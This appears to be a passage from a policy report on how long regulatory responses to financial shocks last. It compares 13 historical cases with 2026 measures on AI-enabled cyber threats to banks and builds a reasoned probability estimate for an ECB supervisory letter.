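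| Limits on program trading | 1987 crash | Exchange curbs the next day | 6 months | Yes | Reversed in 2007 |
| Single-share halts | 2010 flash crash | Trial rule in June 2010 | 5 weeks | Yes | Hardened: stronger system permanent since 2019 |
| Market access rule | 2010 flash crash | Draft already published | 6 months | Yes | Kept |
| Regulation SCI | 2010 flash crash and later failures | Joint inquiry in 2010; draft in 2013 | 4 years 6 months | Yes | Kept |
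| Consolidated audit trail | 2010 flash crash | Draft within 20 days | 2 years 2 months; complete after 14 years | Yes | Diluted |
| SWIFT security programme | 2016 Bangladesh Bank theft | Programme announced within 4 months | 23 months | Yes | Hardened |
| US enhanced cyber standards | Cyber-attacks up to 2016 | Early proposal in October 2016 | Never | Not at the banks covered | Reversed before adoption |
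| EU law on cryptoassets | Libra, 2019 | Warnings the same day | 3 years 11 months | No | Hardened |
| US GENIUS Act | Libra, 2019 | Warnings the same day | 6 years 1 month; OCC rule after 7 years 4 months | No | Hardened: in force from January 2027 |
| SEC proposal on predictive analytics | GameStop, 2021 | Request for comments in August 2021 | Never | Disputed | Reversed before adoption |
| US crypto guidance for banks | FTX collapse, 2022 | Joint warning within 8 weeks | Never | Yes | Reversed in 2025 |
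| US executive order on AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | The order itself, after 11 months | None for banks | No | Reversed in 2025 |

Legal form best separates the responses that lasted from those that did not. Nine of the 13 responses became binding rules, counting the rules of exchanges and payment networks as well as laws and regulations. Eight of those nine are still in place, one in weaker form. Authorities have reversed the other four, which were two proposals, a set of guidance and an executive order.

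The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the four failures are withdrawn proposals, which the table counts as non-binding by definition. The other two ended within about three months of each other, after the same change of president, as did the proposal on predictive analytics, so these three are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The cases suggest that American responses without a binding rule were very exposed to the 2025 change of government. The table can't show how often guidance survives in calmer years, or in countries where a new government doesn't replace the heads of the regulators. The SEC's voluntary guidelines on market technology lasted 25 years and ended only because the SEC replaced them with something stronger.

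Responses also seem more likely to last when they follow harm. Six of the eight that followed real losses are still in place. Of the five that did not clearly follow harm to the people or firms they covered, only the two stablecoin laws remain. Both took years to pass, and in the meantime TerraUSD's collapse caused losses, which Libra never did. If the stablecoin laws are counted as new policy rather than as a late response to Libra, no response in that group has lasted.

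The effect of harm is hard to separate from the effect of legal form, though. Seven of the eight responses that followed losses became binding rules, compared with two of the other five. Losses may help a response last mainly by getting it through the long process of making a rule. The two reversals after real harm only partly fit this explanation. The crypto guidance never became a rule, but Rule 80A did and was still dropped once people stopped believing in it.

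The speed of past responses is a more useful guide for an official who wants a binding measure soon. Among measures that were not already being drafted, the three that most quickly followed the 1987 and 2010 crashes were the single-share halts, Rule 80A and the market-wide halts. All three were exchange rules that the SEC only had to approve. SWIFT also used a rulebook that its members had already accepted. A payment network could respond to AI-enabled attacks in a similar way, for example by requiring members to fix critical flaws in connected systems within a set number of days, but it could not impose that requirement on the rest of a bank's systems.

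### What 13 cases cannot show

The sample is too small for meaningful percentages, and four of the six responses that followed harm and survived were to the events of a single afternoon in 2010. Moving one or two cases to a different row would change the pattern. The labels also involve judgement. The SEC's takeover of the audit trail could change that rule's label from diluted to hardened, and someone who mainly cares about privacy would call the removal of personal data an improvement.

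People also remember these episodes because they led to something, even if only a public withdrawal. No case in the table has lapsed, but that probably reflects the choice of cases more than how regulators behave. When a task force stops meeting or examiners stop asking a question, nobody publishes a notice, so such cases are hard to find. Including failed proposals corrects only some of this bias, because responses that left no trace are still missing.

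Some of the surviving measures have also had much less time to fail than others. Market-wide trading halts have outlasted seven presidencies, while the GENIUS Act has yet to take effect. Survival also doesn't prove that a measure works. After more than three decades and several halts, the SEC still could not say whether halts calm a market.

### Where AI is different

In the nine cases that produced a binding rule, the median time from trigger to rule was 23 months. At that pace, a rule prompted by the Mythos announcement would arrive in March 2028. A comparable model was on sale within weeks of the announcement. Share trading also changed while regulators wrote their rules, but a trading halt designed for the market of 2010 still made sense in 2012. A rule tied to what the best model can do would become outdated sooner.

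Finance authorities also have less power over AI developers than they had over the sources of earlier shocks. The SEC could stop trading because it supervised the exchanges, and Facebook could not launch Libra without the cooperation of regulated companies. AI developers don't depend on finance authorities or banks in this way, and when one developer holds back a capability, others soon match it.

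Stopping Libra made few people less safe, but the June restriction took a defensive tool away from banks. Officials therefore can't assume that a tougher rule on models makes banks safer, the way they could with a limit on orders sent to an exchange.

Finally, AI may never produce an event as clear as the crash of 1987, which had a definite date and was visible in market prices. If an attacker uses a model to find a flaw and steals money through it, the theft may look like any other, and investigators may never learn what tools the attacker had. Losses could grow for years without lawmakers seeing a single alarming day like those that preceded most of the lasting rules in the table. Supervisors could reduce this problem with little effort by asking firms to state in their incident reports whether they found signs that the attacker had used AI, and how sure they are.

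## Judging whether a response will last

The 13 historical cases are too few to show how the 2026 responses will turn out. Four scholars have studied why public measures, mostly in the United States, fade or survive. Their theories conflict in places, but together with the historical cases they suggest six questions that an official can ask soon after an authority announces a response.

### Why attention fades

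In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs divided public attention to a problem into five stages. At first, only experts worry about it. A dramatic event then makes the public alarmed but confident that the government can solve the problem quickly. Next, people learn how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then declines as a newer problem takes over. In the final stage, interest returns only in short bursts.

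Downs wrote that the organisations and programmes governments create during the alarm "almost always persist". One of his examples was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran programmes for President Johnson's War on Poverty and still existed in 1972, though with far too little money for its task. Congress replaced it a few years later and closed its successor in 1981, but the office's Head Start programme for preschool children outlived both agencies. The closure of an AI task force would therefore be weaker evidence that a response had faded than the end of the work the task force had started.

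Downs expected a problem to go through this cycle if most people do not suffer from it, a majority or a powerful minority benefits from the arrangements that cause it, and it is not exciting in itself. AI-enabled attacks on banks fit this description fairly well. Few customers have lost money to them so far, developers profit from selling capable models, and banks save money in the short run by keeping old systems. Installing patches is also unexciting work, even though the Mythos announcement was exciting.

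Downs argued from examples in American domestic policy and gave no typical length for any stage. His theory is a reason to expect attention to fall, but it cannot be used to predict when.

### Whether rules loosen or pile up

John Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, describes a similar cycle in financial regulation, which he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Investors are numerous but scattered, while the financial industry is well organised and well funded. A crisis gives politicians a reason to organise the public against the industry and pass a reform. After the crisis, regulators apply the reform half-heartedly, enforcement weakens, and legislators eventually cut it back.

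In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, Coffee (2018) argues that this happened unusually fast to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress and regulators began to loosen it within a few years, whereas the main American laws that followed the 1929 crash stayed largely intact for about half a century. The Act required limits on bankers' incentive pay, but by the time he wrote, regulators had drafted elaborate rules and adopted none of them. He thinks the Act was vulnerable partly because systemic risk is abstract, which makes issues like leverage ratios harder for the public to understand and care about than fraud.

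Coffee saw much less retreat in the EU. No single party can take control of the whole Union, so the EU is slower both to pass rules and to repeal them. That suggests DORA may last, but doesn't guarantee it. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting about 80% of the companies covered by the EU's sustainability reporting law, little more than two years after the EU adopted it.

Banks also have less reason to oppose the purpose of cyber rules than that of the rules Coffee had in mind. A limit on risky lending reduces a bank's business, whereas a cyber defence protects the bank as well as everyone else. Banks will probably lobby against particular costs and deadlines instead.

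Roberta Romano (2014), in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, worries more about bad rules that last. In her account, legislators feel they must act in a crisis before anyone understands its causes, and they pick up proposals written earlier for a different problem. Because American laws are so hard to repeal, the mistakes stay for years.

Her remedy is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. She suggests a review after five or six years. To stop the review from becoming a formality, the law should specify in advance how to judge success, fund a panel of independent experts and set a timetable that leads to a vote on their advice.

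Coffee answers that the public would have lost interest by the time of the review, so the industry would dominate it and good rules would disappear along with bad ones. He accepts that crisis laws contain errors but says these are usually removed quickly later in the cycle. He also finds it inconsistent of Romano to criticise Congress for acting without evidence and then propose a remedy with little evidence behind it.

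Romano replied that American states had experience with sunset laws, which 35 state legislatures adopted in the late 1970s. The reviews closed some agencies, though no major ones, and improved others. She conceded that research on the results is limited. She also argued that the industry would find public hearings harder to control than a regulator's technical revisions, and that unions and pension funds would attend to oppose the industry.

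She accuses Coffee of contradicting himself, since a process that serves the industry would not also repair bad rules. That charge is weaker than it looks, because banks lobby against expensive rules whether they are good or bad, and the same pressure can remove both. But Coffee therefore can't rely on lobbying to correct mistakes.

Coffee and Romano both cite an audit requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 that was too expensive for small companies. Coffee says officials cut it back quickly, but Romano points out that the smallest companies waited eight years for an exemption. That would be far too slow for a rule about AI.

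The historical record partly supports Romano. The market-wide and single-share trading halts both began as trials, and the SEC improved both before making them permanent. A useful measure can therefore survive a review date, although a specialist regulator can renew a technical trial more easily than a divided Congress can renew a law. The market access rule is evidence against another part of her argument. The SEC had drafted it before the flash crash, and it has lasted, so a proposal that predates a crisis is not always a bad one.

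Romano's later paper, *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (2024), describes a ratchet that keeps adding new rules to old ones. Romano and Coffee can both be right about the same law, although they seem to contradict each other. Dodd-Frank remains on the statute book, but the power it created to place large non-bank firms under Federal Reserve supervision is unused.

### When a reversal is a correction

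Coffee thinks some loosening was justified. Dodd-Frank applied close supervision to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, a threshold he considers probably too low. Congress later raised it to $250 billion, which he thinks may be too high. He calls the right amount of regulation the "Goldilocks point" and admits it is hard to find.

One way to tell a correction from a retreat is to look at the reasons officials give. The New York Stock Exchange was probably making a correction when it abolished its limits on program trading, because economists had already tested the limits and the SEC had doubted their logic for years. The end of the June restriction on Anthropic's models is harder to classify, because the government never explained whether the danger had been serious.

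In 2026 most finance authorities avoided the error Romano describes because they wrote guidance instead of hurried laws. The June restriction came closest to that error, but it did not last because undoing it did not require a legislature.

### Why some reforms survive

In *Reforms at Risk*, Eric Patashnik studied what happened to American reforms after they became law, in areas from airline deregulation to farm subsidies. The reforms that lasted broke up the old arrangement of interests around a policy and changed its politics. The IBM Center for The Business of Government notes in its summary of the book that good administration was not enough. In 1988 Congress extended Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, to cover catastrophic illness, but it repealed the law 16 months later after better-off pensioners objected to paying for it.

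Many reforms fall in between. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, reports Patashnik's mixed verdict on changes to US government purchasing in the 1990s. Career staff supported the changes, and new technology suppliers gained business from them. But the old interest groups survived, including the lawyers who contest government contracts, and Congress went on making policy as before.

Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, distinguish between policies that build their own support (self-reinforcing feedback) and policies that create their own opponents (self-undermining feedback). They want analysts to consider which kind of feedback a policy is likely to produce before a government adopts it, whereas most analysts ask only whether it can pass.

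For cyber defence, new supporters could include companies that sell recovery systems and security chiefs whose budgets grew after April. Banks' own spending can work for or against a requirement, depending on whether the cost is one-off or recurring. The exchanges' investment in the consolidated audit trail made it hard to abandon, but its running costs still led the SEC to cut it back. Similarly, a bank that has already built a separate recovery system has little to gain from abolishing the requirement and may want its rivals to bear the same cost, whereas paying for an expensive annual test gives a bank a continuing reason to lobby against it.

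### Six questions to ask

1. What is its legal form? In the historical record, binding measures lasted far better than the rest.
2. Who can undo it alone? The answer should be a named person or body, with the date when the people in charge might change. If one minister can end the response with a letter, strong support elsewhere may not save it.
3. Does it have an owner and a budget? A response needs a team that will still have the job when the news stops. The ECB and the British regulators recover their supervision costs from the firms they supervise, so they don't depend on an annual vote for the money.
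4. Have firms spent money that gives them a reason to keep it? Equipment they have already bought is better evidence than annual costs they would like to avoid.
5. Does the threat keep recurring, in a form the response still covers? New models help a response last only if its text applies to them.
6. Is there a date for review? The right interval depends on how fast the subject changes. Advice about what models can do needs a review at least every year, while a duty to rebuild critical systems could run for three to five years.

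Adding the answers up into a score would be misleading. The June restriction had a clear legal form and an owner with real power, but the answer to the second question outweighed both. A separate question is whether the response deserves to last. If the evidence behind it was weak, an early review is a strength.

### Five responses of 2026

The last row of the table is a judgement about the end of 2027.

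| Question | UK joint statement | ECB letter | Executive Order 14409 | June export restriction | Planned UK technology-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Guidance | Request for plans under DORA, a binding law | Presidential order with a voluntary review | Binding letter to one company | Draft guidance |
| Who can undo it alone? | The authorities that issued it | The ECB, but DORA would remain | The president | The Commerce Secretary, who did | The regulators |
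| Owner and budget? | Shared owners; regulators charge levies | Each bank's supervisory team; fees from banks | Treasury, NSA and CISA; no new money | Commerce Department | The Bank, PRA and FCA; levies |
| Spending by firms? | Some, but hard to trace to the statement | Probably, since plans had to name resources | Little public evidence | Lost sales gave Anthropic a reason to oppose it | Potentially large, for rebuilding systems |
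| Covers new models? | Yes; names none | Yes; names none | Yes, if the NSA's director includes them | No; named two products | Yes; technology-neutral |
| Date for review? | None | No expiry; questionnaire in February 2027 | Main set-up deadlines have passed | None | Comments due by 26 February 2027 |
| Likely outcome | Hardened, as firmer guidance takes its place | Kept, with uncertain effect on banks | Kept on paper, but may lapse in practice | Already reversed; could return | Adopted, but perhaps diluted |

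The Bank of England's *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* looks weak on its own, because the British authorities promise only to monitor developments and keep talking to the industry. It is more likely to last because the Bank now also runs a Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, whose practical advice on building the tools and controls around a model is published as the Bank of England's *Frontier AI*. The forum gives some staff a continuing reason to work on the subject.

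The planned British rules should last longer than the regulators' separate advice on AI. That advice deals most directly with frontier AI, but it is the easiest part to drop because it is non-binding (Financial News, *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch*, 2026). In the draft rules, the expectation on rebuilding critical systems is most at risk, because banks have not yet paid for it.

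A new president probably won't be able to revoke Executive Order 14409 before January 2029, but Trump could revoke it sooner. It could more easily lapse in practice, because developers can stop submitting models while the order is still in force.

The six questions seem to explain the end of the June restriction well, but this doesn't test them, because the outcome was already known.

### The ECB letter worked through

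A forecast of whether a response will last needs a date and a definition of lasting. The ECB letter counts as having lasted if, on 31 December 2027, the ECB has not withdrawn or weakened its request, supervisors are still checking banks against their plans, and those checks are still affecting what banks do.

Eight of the 13 historical responses are still in place, which gives a starting rate of 62%. If the cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 82%. The uncertainty is wider than that because the cases are not a random sample and several are closely connected.

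This rate also covers much longer periods than the forecast does, because most of the historical measures have had years to fail and the letter will be less than 18 months old at the end of 2027. Excluding the two proposals that never took effect, only one of the 11 remaining responses, President Biden's order on AI, ended within 18 months, though the GENIUS Act is still a month short of that age. That gives a survival rate of 91% (10 of 11), with a plausible range of 62% to 98%.

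The letter is better protected than Biden's order was, because DORA remains in force whatever happens to the letter and no single election can replace the ECB's supervisors. Claudia Buch's term as their chair runs until the end of 2028. But no large euro area bank has yet suffered a disaster of the kind the letter describes, and past responses to real harm lasted better. On balance, 95% is a reasonable figure for the first part.

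The historical cases give no rate for the second part, because none of them lapsed. The best evidence is the ECB's past behavior. In July 2026 it was still pressing banks to fix weaknesses from its 2024 cyber stress test, so it can follow up for at least two years. It has also scheduled a questionnaire and inspections. But it has been issuing fewer orders to banks, and it may decide that other risks are more urgent. These facts suggest a probability of about 85%.

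The third part is the hardest to judge. Banks' progress since the stress test shows they respond to supervisors when they have specific faults to fix, but they set their own targets in the new plans. Banks might also have made the same repairs without the letter. A figure of 60% allows for both.

| Condition at the end of 2027 | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request is still in force | 85% | 95% | 98% |
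| Supervisors still apply it, if it is in force | 75% | 85% | 95% |
| It still affects what banks do, if supervisors apply it | 40% | 60% | 75% |
| All three | 26% | 48% | 70% |

The best guess is 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.60, or about 48%. The letter will very probably survive, but it has only about an even chance of being durable in the full sense. Only the first row uses a historical rate. The other two are judgements, and someone else could reasonably choose different numbers. Raising the third figure from 60% to 75%, for example, lifts the result to 61%.

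New evidence should change the estimate. Suppose the ECB reports in the summer of 2027 that most banks have halved the time they take to make critical repairs without causing more outages. An observer might then raise the second figure to 95% and the third to 80%, which gives an estimate of 72%. If the ECB has published nothing about the plans by the autumn, 65% and 45% would be more suitable for those two figures, and the estimate falls to 28%.

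### Signs to watch by the end of 2027

| When | Sign of hardening | Sign of fading |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027: ECB questionnaire | It asks for repair times, and supervisors compare them with the plans | The ECB postpones it again or repeats its old questions |
| After 26 February: British draft | The final text keeps the expectation on rebuilding systems | No final text by December, or rebuilding becomes something firms should merely "consider" |
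| From 18 March: British incident reports | Regulators publish how long firms take to recover | Regulators collect reports and publish no totals |
| During 2027: Executive Order 14409 | The government publishes the number of models it has tested, or Congress funds the work | Developers release major models with no sign of a review |
| During 2027: export controls | The Commerce Department publishes a technical threshold for all developers | It sends another unexplained letter to one company |
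| Autumn 2027: outside suppliers | The British Treasury designates a major cloud or AI supplier, or the EU adds an AI developer to its list | Neither authority acts, although banks depend on these suppliers more |
| November 2027: ECB annual review | Orders on technology rise from their low level in 2026, or cite the plans | The ECB no longer mentions the plans |

A lack of public statements is weaker evidence than an announcement, because supervisors do much of their work in private. If examiners in 2027 ask for the date of the last full recovery test, and follow up when the answer is poor, the response is still working even if no official mentions it in a speech.

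Some apparent signs that a response is fading are harmless. The British authorities might withdraw their May statement once the final guidance covers the same points. The ECB might stop asking for plans because it has begun to issue orders. Before calling either change a retreat, an observer should check whether the same expectation appears elsewhere and whether it has become stronger or weaker.

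### Whether new models will keep attention alive

Someone could object that it is wrong to assume attention will fade. Downs described problems that drop out of the news, but AI developers keep producing new reasons for alarm. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released stronger models between September and November 2026. Andrew Bailey warned again about models that exploit vulnerabilities, according to TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability* (2026). The British government announced further measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October. If this continues, even weak guidance might survive because people would keep being reminded of it.

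The objection is partly right. Eight months after the Mythos announcement, official interest had not collapsed, and each new model gives supervisors a reason to ask banks about their repairs. That is one reason to put the chance that the ECB still applies its letter as high as 85%.

But a minister can talk about AI throughout 2027 without asking how fast banks install patches, because attention to AI can go to subjects other than bank security. Bailey's warning was also about concentrated investment in AI companies. In September the public argument was largely about human extinction, and at other times it has been about jobs or data centres. Downs expected parts of an old problem to become attached to whatever problem came next.

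A board may also stop listening to warnings if five models in a row prompt dire ones and no bank fails. Each new model also gives officials a reason to issue a new statement, which is easier than checking whether banks followed the old ones. An authority could appear active by publishing a letter every six months, yet never find out whether repairs had become faster.

New models therefore make further responses likely, but do less to keep existing ones working. A quarter with no alarming model release or large banking outage would be a better test of whether a response will last. If supervisors still collect repair times and follow up with the slowest banks then, they no longer need news events to prompt their work.
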